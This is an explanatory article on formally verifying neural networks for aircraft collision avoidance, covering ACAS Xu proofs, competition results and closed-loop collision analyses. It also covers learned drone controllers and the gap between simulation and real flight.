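Researchers have compared their verification tools every year since 2020 in a competition called VNN-COMP. Eight teams took part in 2025, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025). *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 13 tools, which don't include Marabou, the successor to Reluplex.

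The ACAS Xu benchmark applies properties 1 to 4 to all 45 networks and each of the others to one, which makes 186 instances. Each tool had 116 seconds per instance. Three tools settled all 186, proving 139 and finding counterexamples for 47:

- **α,β-CROWN**, the overall winner, combines linear bounds with branch and bound on a graphics processor.
- **PyRAT**, from the French research institute CEA-List, uses another way of tracking how values depend on one another.
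- **Vibecheck** came second overall. Two researchers at Stony Brook University had the AI coding tool Claude Code write it over two months.

These three settled nearly every instance in less than six seconds, though one of the hardest took them 13 to 18 seconds. In 2017, completed proofs of property 1 took 2.7 hours on average. Some of the improvement comes from faster hardware, but better bounds and splitting matter a great deal. SuperSimple, a deliberately simple entry that looks for counterexamples and then tries linear bounds without case splitting, settled only half of the instances.

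The results identify the instances by number, not by property, but the violations are consistent with the instances running in order from property 1 to property 10. If so, property 7, which Reluplex couldn't finish checking, is false, and α,β-CROWN found a counterexample in 0.37 seconds. Property 2 accounts for 39 of the 47 violations. Properties 3 and 4 each fail on only the three networks that the 2017 team left out. Those networks apply when the previous advisory was "clear of conflict" and the aircraft will remain safely separated in height for at least about another minute, so "clear of conflict" is a reasonable answer even with an intruder straight ahead.

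Engineers can now run such proofs without a research group's help. MathWorks' commercial software has had an interface to α,β-CROWN since its first 2026 release, and the company's *Verify VNN-COMP Benchmark for ACAS Xu Neural Networks Using α,β-CROWN* is a worked example.

Success on ACAS Xu doesn't guarantee success on other networks. α,β-CROWN settled 38 of 60 difficult benchmark questions about image classifiers, even though the classifiers' training was meant to make them provably robust. Size alone doesn't determine the outcome, since the same tool settled all 18 questions about an image network with 138 million parameters, roughly 10,000 times as many as an ACAS Xu network has. Some of those questions, however, allowed only a single pixel to change.

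### Can rounding errors invalidate a proof?

The mathematics concerns real numbers, but computers round. In standard double-precision arithmetic, $(10^{16} + 1) - 10^{16}$ gives 0, while $(10^{16} - 10^{16}) + 1$ gives 1. Rounding can cause errors in the proof tool's results and make the network on the aircraft behave slightly differently from the one the tool analysed.

Katz, Barrett and colleagues accepted the risk of rounding errors because exact arithmetic is at least ten times slower. Reluplex measured its accumulated error every 5,000 steps and rebuilt its equations if the error exceeded one in a million. Most runs needed at most two repairs. Katz and colleagues acknowledged that these checks and repairs increase confidence but don't guarantee a correct answer.

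Their results may include an example. They reported that property 2 fails on 35 of the 36 networks they checked. If the competition's instances are in the order described above, the property fails on only 34, and at least five tools proved that it holds on each of the other two. Either a false counterexample caused by rounding or a counting mistake would explain the difference.

The competition's organisers tightened their rules on counterexamples in 2026. They had previously accepted ones that lay slightly outside the permitted region, so one tool could prove a property, another could refute it, and both could count as correct. A counterexample must now lie strictly inside the region, and the organisers run the network on it themselves with a fixed version of standard software. If the output falls short of violating the property by no more than 0.0001, the tool that submitted the counterexample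 still gets its points, but the organisers don't count the result as evidence against a tool that proved the property.

Checking a proof is harder, since there is no single input to run. PyRAT's developers say that it accounts for rounding when it runs on an ordinary processor. A tool could also write out its proof so that a small, separate program can check every step, which Ladner and colleagues name as a long-term goal for the competition. This would catch programming mistakes as well as rounding errors, and programming mistakes are probably the greater danger. Across the main benchmarks, NeuralSAT gave 94 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, and nnenum gave 58. α,β-CROWN gave one, on a benchmark designed to hide counterexamples from the usual search methods. PyRAT and Vibecheck gave none.

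A margin is the best protection against differences between the analysed network and the one on the aircraft. If the tool proves that the right advisory's score is better than every other score by at least 0.01, and the aircraft's computer can change each score by no more than 0.0001, the advisory stays the same. This protection is missing where the top two scores are nearly equal.

### Robust is not the same as correct

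Local robustness is a popular property to prove, and it can be checked without knowing the right answer. A network is locally robust at an input if its advisory stays the same when every input value changes by up to $\delta$. Katz, Barrett and colleagues tested one ACAS Xu network at five points. It was robust up to at least $\delta = 0.1$ at three of them, and the limit lay between 0.025 and 0.05 at the other two. Proof time rose steeply with $\delta$, at one of the points from 6 seconds for $\delta = 0.01$ to four hours for $\delta = 0.1$.

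A network that always answers "clear of conflict" is perfectly robust but useless. A good network must fail the robustness test at some points, because its advisory has to change where the right advisory changes. Robustness becomes useful when combined with the table. If the network gives the table's advisory at a grid point, and all the neighbouring grid points have the same advisory, a robustness proof extends the right answer into the space between them. The 2021 safety-net study did something similar with its boxes.

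### How much do ten properties cover?

Such proofs usually cover very little of what a network does. Property 3 covers about one 40-millionth of the networks' input space, calculated by multiplying the shares it covers of the five input ranges. Real encounters aren't spread evenly over that space, so this fraction doesn't measure how often the property matters. But the property applies only when the two aircraft are at most 1,800 ft apart and closing at more than 1,900 ft/s, so they will meet or pass within a second, too soon for any turn to help. A network could satisfy it and still give bad advice ten seconds earlier, when good advice could help. The property also includes relative headings just below 180 degrees but not those just above −180, which describe almost the same head-on encounter.

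Property 7 covers every range, angle and speed that its network accepts, which is probably why Reluplex couldn't finish it. Tools now settle it in under a second, so there is less reason to keep input regions small. The 2026 competition also introduced a file format for properties that compare several networks or several runs of one network. In 2017, proofs of that kind worked only on small networks. Two new ACAS Xu benchmarks use the format, with 50 instances each, and α,β-CROWN settled all 100. One of the benchmarks tests whether the networks are monotonic, and all 50 of its properties were false.

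Proving box by box that the network agrees with the whole decision table would avoid having to think of every rule separately, but this relies on the table being right.

### When the reference tables break the rules

*Reluplex* tested the properties on networks. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* tests them on the five reference tables, using its exact compressed copies. Six of the ten hold wherever they apply. The other four fail on some of the tables:

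| Property | Fails when the previous advisory was |
|---|---|
| 1 | Clear of conflict, strong left or strong right |
| 2 | Clear of conflict, strong left or strong right |
| 5 | Weak right or strong right |
| 7 | Weak left or weak right |

The researchers looked up every counterexample in the original tables and confirmed it, so compression didn't cause these failures.

However, they don't show that the tables are unsafe. The 2017 team wrote properties 5 and 7 only for the case where the previous advisory was "clear of conflict", and both hold on that table. An aircraft that is already turning right may well need different advice from one flying straight. Properties 1 and 2 are harder to interpret, because they concern scores and the compressed copies store only the best advisory. The researchers must have restated them, perhaps in a stricter form. A stricter form could explain why the 2026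 tools proved property 1 on all 45 networks while three of the five tables appear to break it. The networks were also probably trained on an earlier version of the table.

Properties 7 and 8, by contrast, hold on the table for the relevant previous advisory, but the corresponding network violates them. These violations are the clearest signs of copying errors, although the counterexamples could lie between grid points, where the table has no entries to compare with.

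The researchers ask whether the "ground truth" should be the table or the higher-level rules. Neither seems sufficient alone. An optimisation produced the table's advisories, so nobody wrote a rule that an intruder from the left calls for a strong right turn. Rules like that were added later to describe what sensible advice should look like. An optimised table can break one because the rule is too broad or because something is missing from the model. Muraro's retraining experiment ran into the same conflict between table and rules.

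A proof can show that a network disagrees with a rule and identify the exact encounter where this happens. To find out which of them is wrong, someone has to follow that encounter for the next half-minute and see whether the aircraft collide.

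## Does a network that passes those proofs keep two aircraft apart?

A network that passes those proofs may still fail to keep two aircraft apart, because the proofs cover single decisions, and each advisory changes the situation in which the network chooses the next one. Closed-loop safety means that no sequence of decisions ends in a near mid-air collision (NMAC). Proving it requires a model of how both aircraft move, as well as the network itself.

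Researchers have proved closed-loop safety for HCAS, the simplified horizontal system, at one fixed pair of speeds. When others tried to prove it for the prototype ACAS Xu networks over their full range of speeds, they found collisions within about a minute of computing.

### How sensible advisories can end in a collision

*Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian and Kochenderfer, 2019) gives an example from VCAS, the simplified vertical system. An intruder is just above the ownship, so the network advises a descent. The pilot is still following an earlier advisory to climb, and takes the ownship up through the intruder's altitude. The intruder is now below, so the network advises a climb. If the pilot has just begun the descent advised earlier, the ownship heads back towards the intruder.

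Each advisory suits the positions at that moment, and all of them would satisfy a rule such as "descend if the intruder is above". Together, though, they keep the two aircraft at nearly the same height. Julian and Kochenderfer found that, with a pilot delay of three seconds, the advisories could keep reversing until a near mid-air collision (NMAC). Adding a rule that blocks a second reversal solved the problem.

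### Working forwards or backwards

Reachability analysis finds every situation that can follow from a given one or lead to it. Imagine a map divided into squares, with a cliff in the middle and walkers entering at the edge. An arrow in each square shows where a walker there goes next.

Forward reachability starts at the edge of the map. It colours the edge squares, then the squares their arrows point to, and so on. If the colour stops spreading before it reaches the cliff, no walker will fall. Backward reachability starts at the cliff and colours the squares whose arrows point to it, then the squares that lead to those, and so on. If the colour stops spreading before it reaches the edge, no walker will fall. If it does reach the edge, some walker will fall, and the chain of arrows from there to the cliff is the route.

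Each square on the map represents a small range of distances, angles and speeds in an encounter, usually called a cell. An arrow shows where one second of flight under the network's advisory can lead. The cliff represents a near mid-air collision (NMAC), and the edge of the map is the distance at which the system starts to work. It is difficult to work out where the arrows lead because a cell contains infinitely many positions, and the network may give different advisories in different parts of it.

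### A proof for the simplified system

Julian and Kochenderfer worked forwards. For each cell, a proof tool listed every advisory the network could give inside it, and the analysis then treated each one as possible everywhere in the cell. The analysis therefore covers every encounter that can happen, along with some that can't. If none of them contains an NMAC, the real system is safe.

The HCAS analysis used 74.1 million cells. Checking five advisories in each cell for each of 40 networks took 14.8 billion queries and 227 CPU-hours (hours of work for a single processor). The ownship always flew at 200 ft/s (about 118 knots) and turned at exactly the advised rate, while the intruder flew straight at 185 ft/s (about 110 knots). Under these conditions, the networks always kept the aircraft at least 1,046 ft apart, about twice the 500 ft that defines an NMAC. The set of reachable cells eventually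 stopped changing, so the guarantee has no time limit.

However, the proof failed when the turn rates could differ even slightly from the advised ones, when the two aircraft had equal speeds, or when the measured position could be wrong by 5% of the range. With the position error, many cells allowed both a strong left and a strong right turn, so the analysis couldn't rule out endless reversals. These failures don't show that the real system would have an NMAC, because they may come from the impossible encounters that the method adds. Networks retrained with a lower penalty for alerting tolerated turn-rate errors of 0.2 degrees per second but alerted more often.

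The VCAS proof took only 5.5 CPU-hours and was more robust. With an intruder in level flight and no pilot delay, it still held when the pilot's acceleration differed from the expected value by up to 5 ft/s².

Such a proof applies only to the networks the researchers analysed. Christensen and colleagues trained new networks for their HCAS and VCAS safety nets, so the 2019 proofs don't cover them. The 2019 HCAS networks also received the intruder's position as distances ahead and to the side instead of the usual range and bearing, which avoids the jump in the bearing between −180 and 180 degrees.

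### Tracing collisions backwards

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, analysed the 45 public ACAS Xu networks. They let the ownship fly at 100 to 1,200 ft/s and the intruder at up to 1,200 ft/s, and otherwise assumed the most favourable conditions: perfect sensors, instant and exact obedience to the networks' advisories, and an intruder that flies straight at constant speed. A system that is unsafe under these conditions can't be safe in general.

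Their method has five steps:

1. **Round the situation.** Before each decision, the system rounds positions to a 500 ft grid, speeds to steps of 100 ft/s and headings to steps of 1.5 degrees. Every situation in a cell then gets the same advisory, so running the network once settles the whole cell.
2. **List the collisions.** Four position cells cover the NMAC zone. Combining them with 11 ownship speeds, 12 intruder speeds, 240 headings, five advisories and two kinds of vertical motion gives 1,267,200 cases.
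3. **Go back one second.** For each case, calculate where the aircraft must have been a second earlier if the ownship was following that advisory.
4. **Run the networks on those earlier positions.** Discard any position where the network would have given a different advisory.
5. **Repeat.** If no positions remain, the collision can't happen. If the trail leads back to aircraft more than 60,760 ft apart (10 nautical miles), where the system isn't yet active, an ordinary encounter can end in that collision.

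Rounding changes the system, so a collision found this way might not happen in the original system. Bak and Tran therefore replayed each collision with unrounded inputs. If it disappeared, they halved the grid spacing and searched again. In principle, this continues until they either prove the rounded system safe or find a collision in the original one. With the full range of speeds, they usually found a collision in the original system in less than a minute.

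They describe four examples in detail, two of which come from later searches over narrower ranges of speed:

| Ownship speed | Intruder speed | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 140 ft/s | 1,113 ft/s | The ownship began turning right as soon as the intruder came into range, but an NMAC followed 56 seconds later |
| 114 ft/s | 1,100 ft/s | The ownship turned back into the path of an intruder approaching from behind |
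| 964 ft/s | 1,198 ft/s | The aircraft started at different altitudes, and the ownship kept turning right until they met |
| 111 ft/s | 390 ft/s | A left turn changed to a strong right turn as the bearing jumped from −180 to 180 degrees |

The second example is the most worrying, because the system caused the collision. The starting positions and speeds imply that the intruder would have passed about 4,300 ft away if the ownship had flown straight. Instead, the networks advised right turns for 54 seconds and brought the aircraft within 254 ft of each other. Bak and Tran point out that a system can have a good risk ratio and still create collisions like this one.

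For the first example, they suggest that the system may need to start working at a longer range, but the geometry suggests that the problem was the choice of turn. When the turn began, the ownship was about 6,200 ft from the intruder's line of flight. A weak left turn, held until the aircraft were flying in opposite directions, would have taken it only about 3,500 ft closer to that line. The weak right turn that the networks advised took it almost to the line.

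In the fourth example, the advisory changed about 17 seconds before the end of a 159-second encounter. Bak and Tran think the jump in the bearing probably caused the change. The aircraft were moving smoothly at constant speed, so little else changed abruptly in that second, though the timing doesn't prove the cause.

### The speeds at which the rounded system is safe

Many of the collisions involved a slow ownship and a fast intruder, so Bak and Tran tried again with a finer grid and only ownship speeds of 1,000 to 1,200 ft/s. They proved that the rounded system was safe at these speeds by checking 3.7 million cases, which took 32 minutes on a server with 128 virtual processors. The third example in the table, at 964 ft/s, is just below this range.

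This result has little practical use, since 1,000 ft/s is about 590 knots, faster than airliners normally cruise and much faster than most drones. It also applies only to the system with rounding. The analysis checks for an NMAC only once a second, so it could miss one: at a closing speed of 2,000 ft/s, an aircraft can cross the 1,000 ft wide NMAC zone in half a second. Bak and Tran say the method could be extended to continuous time.

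Working backwards takes much less computation than working forwards. At the fixed speeds of the HCAS study, Bak and Tran proved the rounded ACAS Xu system safe in 61 seconds, although its networks are larger than the HCAS ones. That is about two CPU-hours if all 128 processors were busy, compared with 227 for the HCAS proof. The guarantees differ, however, because the HCAS proof didn't depend on rounding.

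An earlier study of the same prototype, *Neural Network Verification Methods for Closed-Loop ACAS Xu Properties* by Manzanas Lopez, Johnson and colleagues, found no collisions. It used forward reachability on ten encounters, including a head-on approach and two tail chases. One of its two tools covered ownship starting positions spread over an area of 10,000 by 400 ft. The later collisions don't contradict this result, because each of the ten encounters had fixed speeds and headings, and all were at a single altitude. But they do show how easily a set of reasonable-looking scenarios can miss the dangerous ones.

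### What random simulation would have found

Bak and Tran also simulated encounters under the same ideal assumptions, in batches of 1.5 million, the number used in an earlier evaluation of the networks. They ran 100 batches with both aircraft at the same altitude and 100 with vertical motion:

| | Same altitude | With vertical motion |
|---|---|---|
| Average unsafe encounters per 1.5 million | 17.07 | 0.07 |
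| Fastest ownship in any unsafe simulation | 452 ft/s | 343 ft/s |
| Fastest ownship in a collision found by working backwards | 882 ft/s | 964 ft/s |

Unsafe encounters are rarer with vertical motion because the aircraft have to be close horizontally at the moment they reach the same altitude. A tester who ran a single batch of 1.5 million would have had about a 93% chance of finding no collision. The simulations gave every speed and angle in the permitted range the same weight, so these figures aren't collision rates for real traffic. An encounter model would make some of these situations much rarer and others more common.

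### From prototype networks to the real tables

The collisions don't show that the standardised ACAS Xu is unsafe, because it uses a table and the networks are copies of an early prototype. Bak and Tran didn't test the original table in the same encounters, so the fault could lie in the copying or in the table. The standardised system also has to handle conditions that their analysis left out, such as sensor noise and turning intruders.

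In *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories* (2016), Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues directly analysed a development version of the ACAS X vertical table. Because the whole table was too complex to analyse together with the aircraft's motion, they worked out when each advisory is safe, proved this with a theorem prover, and compared the table with the result.

Suppose that both aircraft are level at the same altitude, and the advisory is to climb at 1,500 ft/min, or 25 ft/s. The model assumes that the pilot responds within five seconds and then accelerates upwards at a quarter of a g or more, about 8 ft/s². Once the ownship is climbing at 25 ft/s, its height gain $t$ seconds after the pilot's response is at least

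$$25t - \frac{25^2}{2 \times 8.05} \approx 25t - 39 \text{ ft}.$$

The aircraft gains the required 100 ft after about 5.6 seconds, or 10.6 seconds including the delay. The advisory is therefore safe if the intruder takes longer than that to come within 500 ft horizontally. The proved conditions cover every starting height and speed in the same way, and every stronger pilot response.

An advisory that isn't safe on its own may still be acceptable if the system can correct it in time. Jeannin and colleagues call such an advisory "safeable" and proved separate conditions for it. They then checked all 648 billion situations stored in the table, which took about eight days on a 480-core cluster. They counted an advisory that broke the conditions as a counterexample only if another available advisory would have met them.

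Jeannin and colleagues found conflicts between the table and the conditions, including some unexpected behaviour. Not all of these are dangerous, because the conditions are cautious and rule out some safe advisories. The comparison covers only the stored grid points, while ACAS X interpolates between them, so they call it a thorough test rather than a verification. The version they tested predates the first ACAS Xa standard by at least two years, so later tuning may have removed some of the conflicts.

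Their model assumes that the intruder flies straight at a constant vertical speed. *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* drops this assumption and treats the encounter as a game between two pilots who decide independently. It proves that under certain conditions the ownship always has a manoeuvre that prevents an NMAC, whatever the intruder does within set limits. The limits are necessary because no logic can guarantee an escape from an intruder that is strictly more manoeuvrable than the ownship. The proof does not show that the table outputs such a manoeuvre.

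*Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (2024) extends proofs of this kind to VCAS neural networks, which avoids having to follow the aircraft second by second. Proving the "do not climb" and "do not descend" advisories safe for unlimited time took about 20 minutes each. The same analysis found an unsafe reversal, in which a network first advises a climb and then a descent at 1,500 ft/min or more.

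All these proofs concern whether an NMAC is possible, however unlikely. The optimisation allows for rare movements and accepts a small risk from them, so Julian and Kochenderfer had to assume more predictable aircraft in their proofs. *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* (2021) instead seeks a guarantee about the probability of a collision for VCAS-style networks. This is closer to how engineers measure collision avoidance systems, but the guarantee depends on the probabilities assumed for different movements.

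### What closed-loop tools can do in 2026

Closed-loop tools have their own annual comparison, ARCH-COMP. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) reports that four tools attempted 12 benchmarks. The benchmarks include a version of VCAS but not the full set of ACAS Xu networks.

The VCAS benchmark starts with an intruder 129 to 133 ft below the ownship, which is descending towards it. The ownship must stay more than 100 ft away vertically for ten seconds, so it has at most 33 ft in which to stop descending. At a descent rate $v$ and an upward acceleration $a$, stopping takes a distance of $v^2/2a$. Two tools tested both a middle value for the pilot's acceleration and the least helpful one, and their results agreed. The distances here assume an immediate advisory to stop descending or to climb:

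| Descent rate | Distance to stop, middle acceleration | Result | Distance to stop, least helpful acceleration | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19.5 ft/s | 20 ft | Safe | 24 ft | Safe |
| 22.5 ft/s | 27 ft | Safe | 31 ft | Unsafe |
| 25.5 ft/s | 35 ft | Unsafe | 40 ft | Unsafe |
| 28.5 ft/s | 43 ft | Unsafe | 50 ft | Unsafe |

The stopping distances predict these results. At 28.5 ft/s, even the strongest climb advisory in the benchmark would need 38 ft to stop the descent, so no network could pass. Most of these failures therefore come from the starting conditions rather than bad advisories. Each tool settled every case in less than half a second, but the benchmark covers only a narrow range of altitudes and four descent rates.

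Another benchmark is a simulated quadrotor with 12 state variables. A neural network has to bring it to a set height and keep it there during a five-second flight. One tool proved in 33 seconds that the network does this, and another took 58 minutes. A third proved it only for a range of starting positions and speeds one hundredth as wide in each variable.

Sasaki and colleagues report that the tools solved essentially the same cases as in 2025, although one of them became much faster. No network in the set has more than a thousand units or five hidden layers, and a spacecraft-docking benchmark remains unsolved. Networks that act often are also harder to verify, because each decision can add to the error in the calculated range of positions. Only one tool could verify a network that balances a pole on a cart with 50 decisions a second, and only for a reduced range of starting conditions.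 The quadrotor's network makes only 10 decisions a second, while the inner control loops of a real drone run hundreds of times a second.

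## What makes learned drone control and obstacle detection harder to get right?

Learned drone control and obstacle detection are harder to get right because nobody has a list of the right answers. With ACAS Xu, engineers can compare a network with the decision table entry by entry, count its errors and store a correction for each one. No such table exists for the airflow under a landing drone, the motor commands for a sharp turn or the pixels of an oncoming aircraft. Designers know these functions only through recorded flights, labelled images, a simulator or a formula that scores each flight, so they can measure a network's errors only on those examples.

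How much harm an unlisted error can do depends on whether the network only corrects a conventional controller or replaces it.

### Learning only the missing force

A drone's motion follows Newton's second law, which Shi, Shi and colleagues (2018), in *Neural Lander*, write as

$$m\dot{v} = mg + Rf_u + f_a.$$

Here $m$ is the drone's mass, $\dot{v}$ its acceleration and $g$ gravity. The term $f_u$ is the thrust the rotors should produce at their current speeds, and $R$ rotates it to match the drone's tilt. Engineers know these terms well. The last term, $f_a$, is the residual force, which covers everything else, such as air drag and the extra lift close to the ground. Textbook formulas for that lift assume a steady airflow, which a landing drone rarely has.

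The network in *Neural Lander* learns only $f_a$, the unknown force from the air. No sensor measures this force directly, but it equals the drone's mass times its measured acceleration, minus the known forces of gravity and thrust. Suppose a 1.47 kg drone, which weighs 14.4 N, hovers just above the floor at a motor speed that should produce 13.4 N of thrust. The air must be pushing it up with the other 1 N. A controller that ignores this force commands too much thrust, and the drone floats above the floor instead of landing.

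An expert pilot flew the drone for about six minutes to collect the training data. In later flights, the controller calculated the total force it needed and subtracted the force estimated by the network, so the motors supplied only the rest. The conventional controller had a height error of 13 cm when landing, which the learned correction removed. When the drone flew low over a table and past its edge, the correction reduced the height error from 15.3 to 2.7 cm. For that test, Shi and colleagues trained a new network that also received the drone's horizontal position. The network learned where the table stood, so its estimates would have been wrong if the table had been moved.

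### Why the network must not be too steep

The steepness of a network is the most that its output can change when its input changes by one unit. Mathematicians call this the Lipschitz constant. It is the smallest $L$ for which

$$\|f(x) - f(x')\| \le L\,\|x - x'\|$$

holds for every pair of inputs. A weight matrix $W$ can stretch the distance between two inputs by at most a factor $\sigma(W)$, its largest singular value, and a ReLU never stretches it. The steepness of the whole network is therefore at most the product of these factors. With five matrices that each stretch distances by up to 2, it could be as high as 32. Shi and colleagues rescale the matrices during training so that the product never exceeds a chosen limit, a technique called spectral normalisation.

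The stability proof needs this limit because the calculation is circular. The residual force depends on the motor speeds, but the controller needs the force to choose the speeds. The controller therefore estimates the force from the previous motor command, calculates a new command, and repeats. If the network is not too steep, each repetition shrinks the error, for example from 8 units to 4, then 2, then 1. If the network is too steep, the error might grow to 12, 18 and 27, and the commands would not settle. The error shrinks if $\sigma(B_0^{-1})\,L_a < 1$, where $L_a$ is the limit on the network's steepness and $B_0$ converts squared motor speeds into thrust and twist.

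The proof then shows that the position error settles to no more than

$$\frac{\epsilon_m}{\lambda_{\min}(\Lambda)\,\bigl(\lambda_{\min}(K_v) - L_a\rho\bigr)}.$$

$\Lambda$ and $K_v$ are the controller's gains, which set how strongly it reacts to errors in position and speed. $\lambda_{\min}$ is the smallest value of a gain in any direction. The small number $\rho$ limits how much the command changes from one cycle to the next, and $\epsilon_m$ is the network's largest error in estimating the force. With made-up values of 1 N for the largest error, 2 for the first gain and 5 for the bracket, the drone ends up within 10 cm of its target.

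The weak point is $\epsilon_m$, the largest error anywhere in the operating range. The proof assumes that this error has some limit but doesn't establish its value, and the training data show the error only where the pilot flew. Limiting the network's steepness helps a little here too, because the error of a slowly changing network can't jump close to a point where the network was right, unless the true force changes suddenly, as it does at the edge of a table.

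Even so, the limit made a practical difference. Without it, the network sometimes produced unexpected commands that crashed the drone.

### Adapting to the wind

Wind changes the residual force from minute to minute. In *Neural-Fly Enables Rapid Learning for Agile Flight in Strong Winds* (O'Connell, Shi and colleagues, 2022), a network $\phi$, trained in advance, describes how the force depends on the drone's own motion. A short list of coefficients $\hat{a}$ describes the wind, and the estimated force is their product, $\hat{f} = \phi\,\hat{a}$. The drone updates only the coefficients in flight, because retraining the whole network would be too slow and could produce unpredictable outputs that destabilise the drone.

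The training data came from 12 minutes of flight in winds of up to 6.1 m/s. The researchers then flew a figure of eight in a wind tunnel and measured the average distance from the intended path, in centimetres:

| Wind | Conventional controller | INDI, an adaptive controller without learning | Neural-Fly without the trained network | Neural-Fly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.8 | 6.3 | 5.0 | 2.9 |
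| 4.2 m/s | 9.9 | 5.9 | 5.7 | 3.7 |
| 8.5 m/s | 14.7 | 8.2 | 6.9 | 5.3 |
| 12.1 m/s | 21.6 | 10.1 | 11.2 | 8.7 |
| Varying, 6.1 to 10.9 m/s | 28.2 | 10.3 | 12.1 | 6.9 |

Neural-Fly did best in every wind, including those stronger than any in its training data. Its lead over INDI was smallest in the strongest wind, at 14%, compared with 54% in still air. A version trained on flights of a smaller drone did almost as well, with an average error of 9.4 cm in the strongest wind.

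Each figure is an average over six laps, or about 38 seconds of flight. That is enough to compare controllers but gives little evidence about rare large errors. In another test, the drone flew through gates with about 10 cm to spare, where a single large error would matter more than the average error.

If the network's force estimate is zero, the conventional controller in *Neural Lander* still works, but less accurately. A designer can also cap the estimate, at 2 N for example, so that the network can change the commanded force by no more than that amount. A fully learned controller has neither protection.

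### Learning the whole manoeuvre

The best-known early success of that kind is Swift, a drone that raced against three human champions in *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues, 2023). Its control network has two layers of 128 units. Many times a second, the network receives the drone's estimated position, speed and orientation and the location of the next gate, and it outputs a thrust and three rates of rotation. A conventional inner loop turns these into motor commands.

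Kaufmann and colleagues trained the network by reinforcement learning in a simulator, with this reward at each step:

$$r_t = r_t^{\text{prog}} + r_t^{\text{perc}} + r_t^{\text{cmd}} - r_t^{\text{crash}}.$$

The reward function favours progress towards the next gate, keeping that gate in the camera's view and smooth commands, and it subtracts 5 points for a crash. Training took 100 million simulated steps, which ran in 50 minutes on a single workstation.

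Swift won 15 of its 25 races. It lost four by hitting its opponent, four by hitting a gate and two by being slower. The crash penalty in training covered hitting a gate or the ground and leaving the permitted area, but not hitting another drone. The network was not trained to avoid an opponent, and its inputs did not include the opponent's position.

A later system, MonoRace, drops the inner loop. Its network has three layers of 64 units and sends commands straight to the motors 500 times a second, so a command can go from zero to full power in 2 milliseconds. Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues (2026) report in *MonoRace* that it won a competition in Abu Dhabi in April 2025 and beat three human world champions in a knockout tournament. It reached 100 km/h using one camera and its motion sensors. In the final, however, the organisers recorded no finishing time for either the drone or its human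 opponent.

The team trained several networks and named each after its best time in seconds. M16 was the fastest. M23, the most reliable, completed 38 of its 43 flights, and most of its failures came from hardware or development work. M17, which won the main time trial, completed five of its seven flights. These are good results for racing, where a team may accept an occasional crash in return for speed.

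The control network has 192 hidden units, which makes it smaller than a single ACAS Xu network, so its size alone wouldn't prevent a proof. A proof is difficult because a property such as "never hits a gate" concerns the whole flight, and a 16-second race takes about 8,000 decisions. The closed-loop tools have trouble with far fewer decisions, and they would also need an accurate model of the air and of the camera's errors.

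### What the simulator leaves out

A network trained to fly a simulated drone may fail on the real one because the air behaves differently or the sensors make errors that the simulator doesn't produce. This is called the simulation-to-reality gap. Designers have tried measuring it, training networks for a wide range of conditions, and letting them adapt in flight.

Kaufmann and colleagues measured the gap between simulation and reality in three flights on the real track, lasting about 50 seconds in all, while external cameras recorded the drone's true position. They used the differences to model the sensor errors and the forces missing from the simulator, added these models to it and trained the network further. When they tested this method in a more realistic simulation, it completed the track, while three alternatives couldn't finish a single lap. The corrections are specific to one drone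 on one track, though, and they depend on having the external cameras. *On Your Own* (2025) describes a racing drone that beat professional pilots in an arena with such equipment, but was only competitive against a champion in an arena without it.

Bahnam and colleagues had no external cameras, so they varied the simulator at random. In each simulated flight, quantities such as drag, motor strength and response time differed from their expected values, by up to 50% in most cases for M23. A network that can control all these simulated drones can probably control the real one. During the fastest real lap, the drone stayed under control even though the measured forces sometimes differed from the expected values by more than 30%. The network loses some precision because it has to suit the whole range of drones instead of only the one it flies.

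They then compared the simulator's predictions with real flights. The simulator predicted lap times well but crashes less well, because it didn't accurately model the camera system's errors in estimating the drone's position. All the networks succeeded in about 90% of simulated flights, but M17 crashed in two of seven real ones. Both times, hard manoeuvres and vibration had pushed the accelerometer past its limit of 16 g, and the drone's position estimate failed. The team changed the software to use a prediction from a physics model of the drone whenever the accelerometer exceeded its limit, and the next three flights succeeded. Three successes are encouraging but still compatible, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate as high as 63%.

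Simulation is a poor replacement for flight tests when the goal is to predict crashes, because crashes often come from something the simulator's designers left out. It predicts lap times better, because those depend on the ordinary physics of flight, which a simulator gets roughly right.

Newer networks adapt while flying. *RAPTOR* (2025) describes a network of only 2,084 parameters that flew ten different real quadrotors, weighing from 32 g to 2.4 kg, without retraining. Its developers sampled 1,000 simulated quadrotors, trained a "teacher" network for each by reinforcement learning, and trained one small network to imitate all the teachers. The small network uses its memory to identify within milliseconds what kind of drone it is flying. The teachers provide reference answers to check the small network against, but only for simulated drones, and each teacher may itself be wrong.

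*Embodiment-conditioned Generalist Control for Multirotor Aerial Robots* (2026) instead gives the network a matrix that describes the airframe by relating each motor's thrust to the resulting acceleration. One network flew three very different six-rotor drones, including one with its rotors at random angles. How well such a network performs is limited by how accurate the matrix is, and if a propeller chips in flight, the matrix no longer fits the drone.

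In MonoRace, one network finds the gates, conventional software estimates the drone's position, and the control network treats that estimate as exact. *SkyDreamer* (2025) instead describes a network that converts outlines of the gates in the camera image directly into motor commands, and a drone that uses it to fly manoeuvres such as an inverted loop. With this design, training can account for poor images, but engineers no longer have a position estimate to check for errors.

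For drones flying in groups, Butler and colleagues warn that coordination methods that work in simulation may oscillate or deadlock with real vehicles, and that networks may stay within limits during training but break them in new situations.

### An aircraft a few pixels wide

A drone that shares the sky has to find other aircraft that may be anywhere, which is harder than finding the large gates in known places that racing drones look for. On a 12-megapixel camera with 4,000 pixels across a 60-degree view, a light aeroplane 2 km away with an 11 m wingspan is about 21 pixels wide. Seen head-on, its wings are less than a pixel thick, and its body, about 1.2 m across, covers roughly five pixels. At a closing speed of 100 m/s, the two aircraft would meet in 20 seconds.

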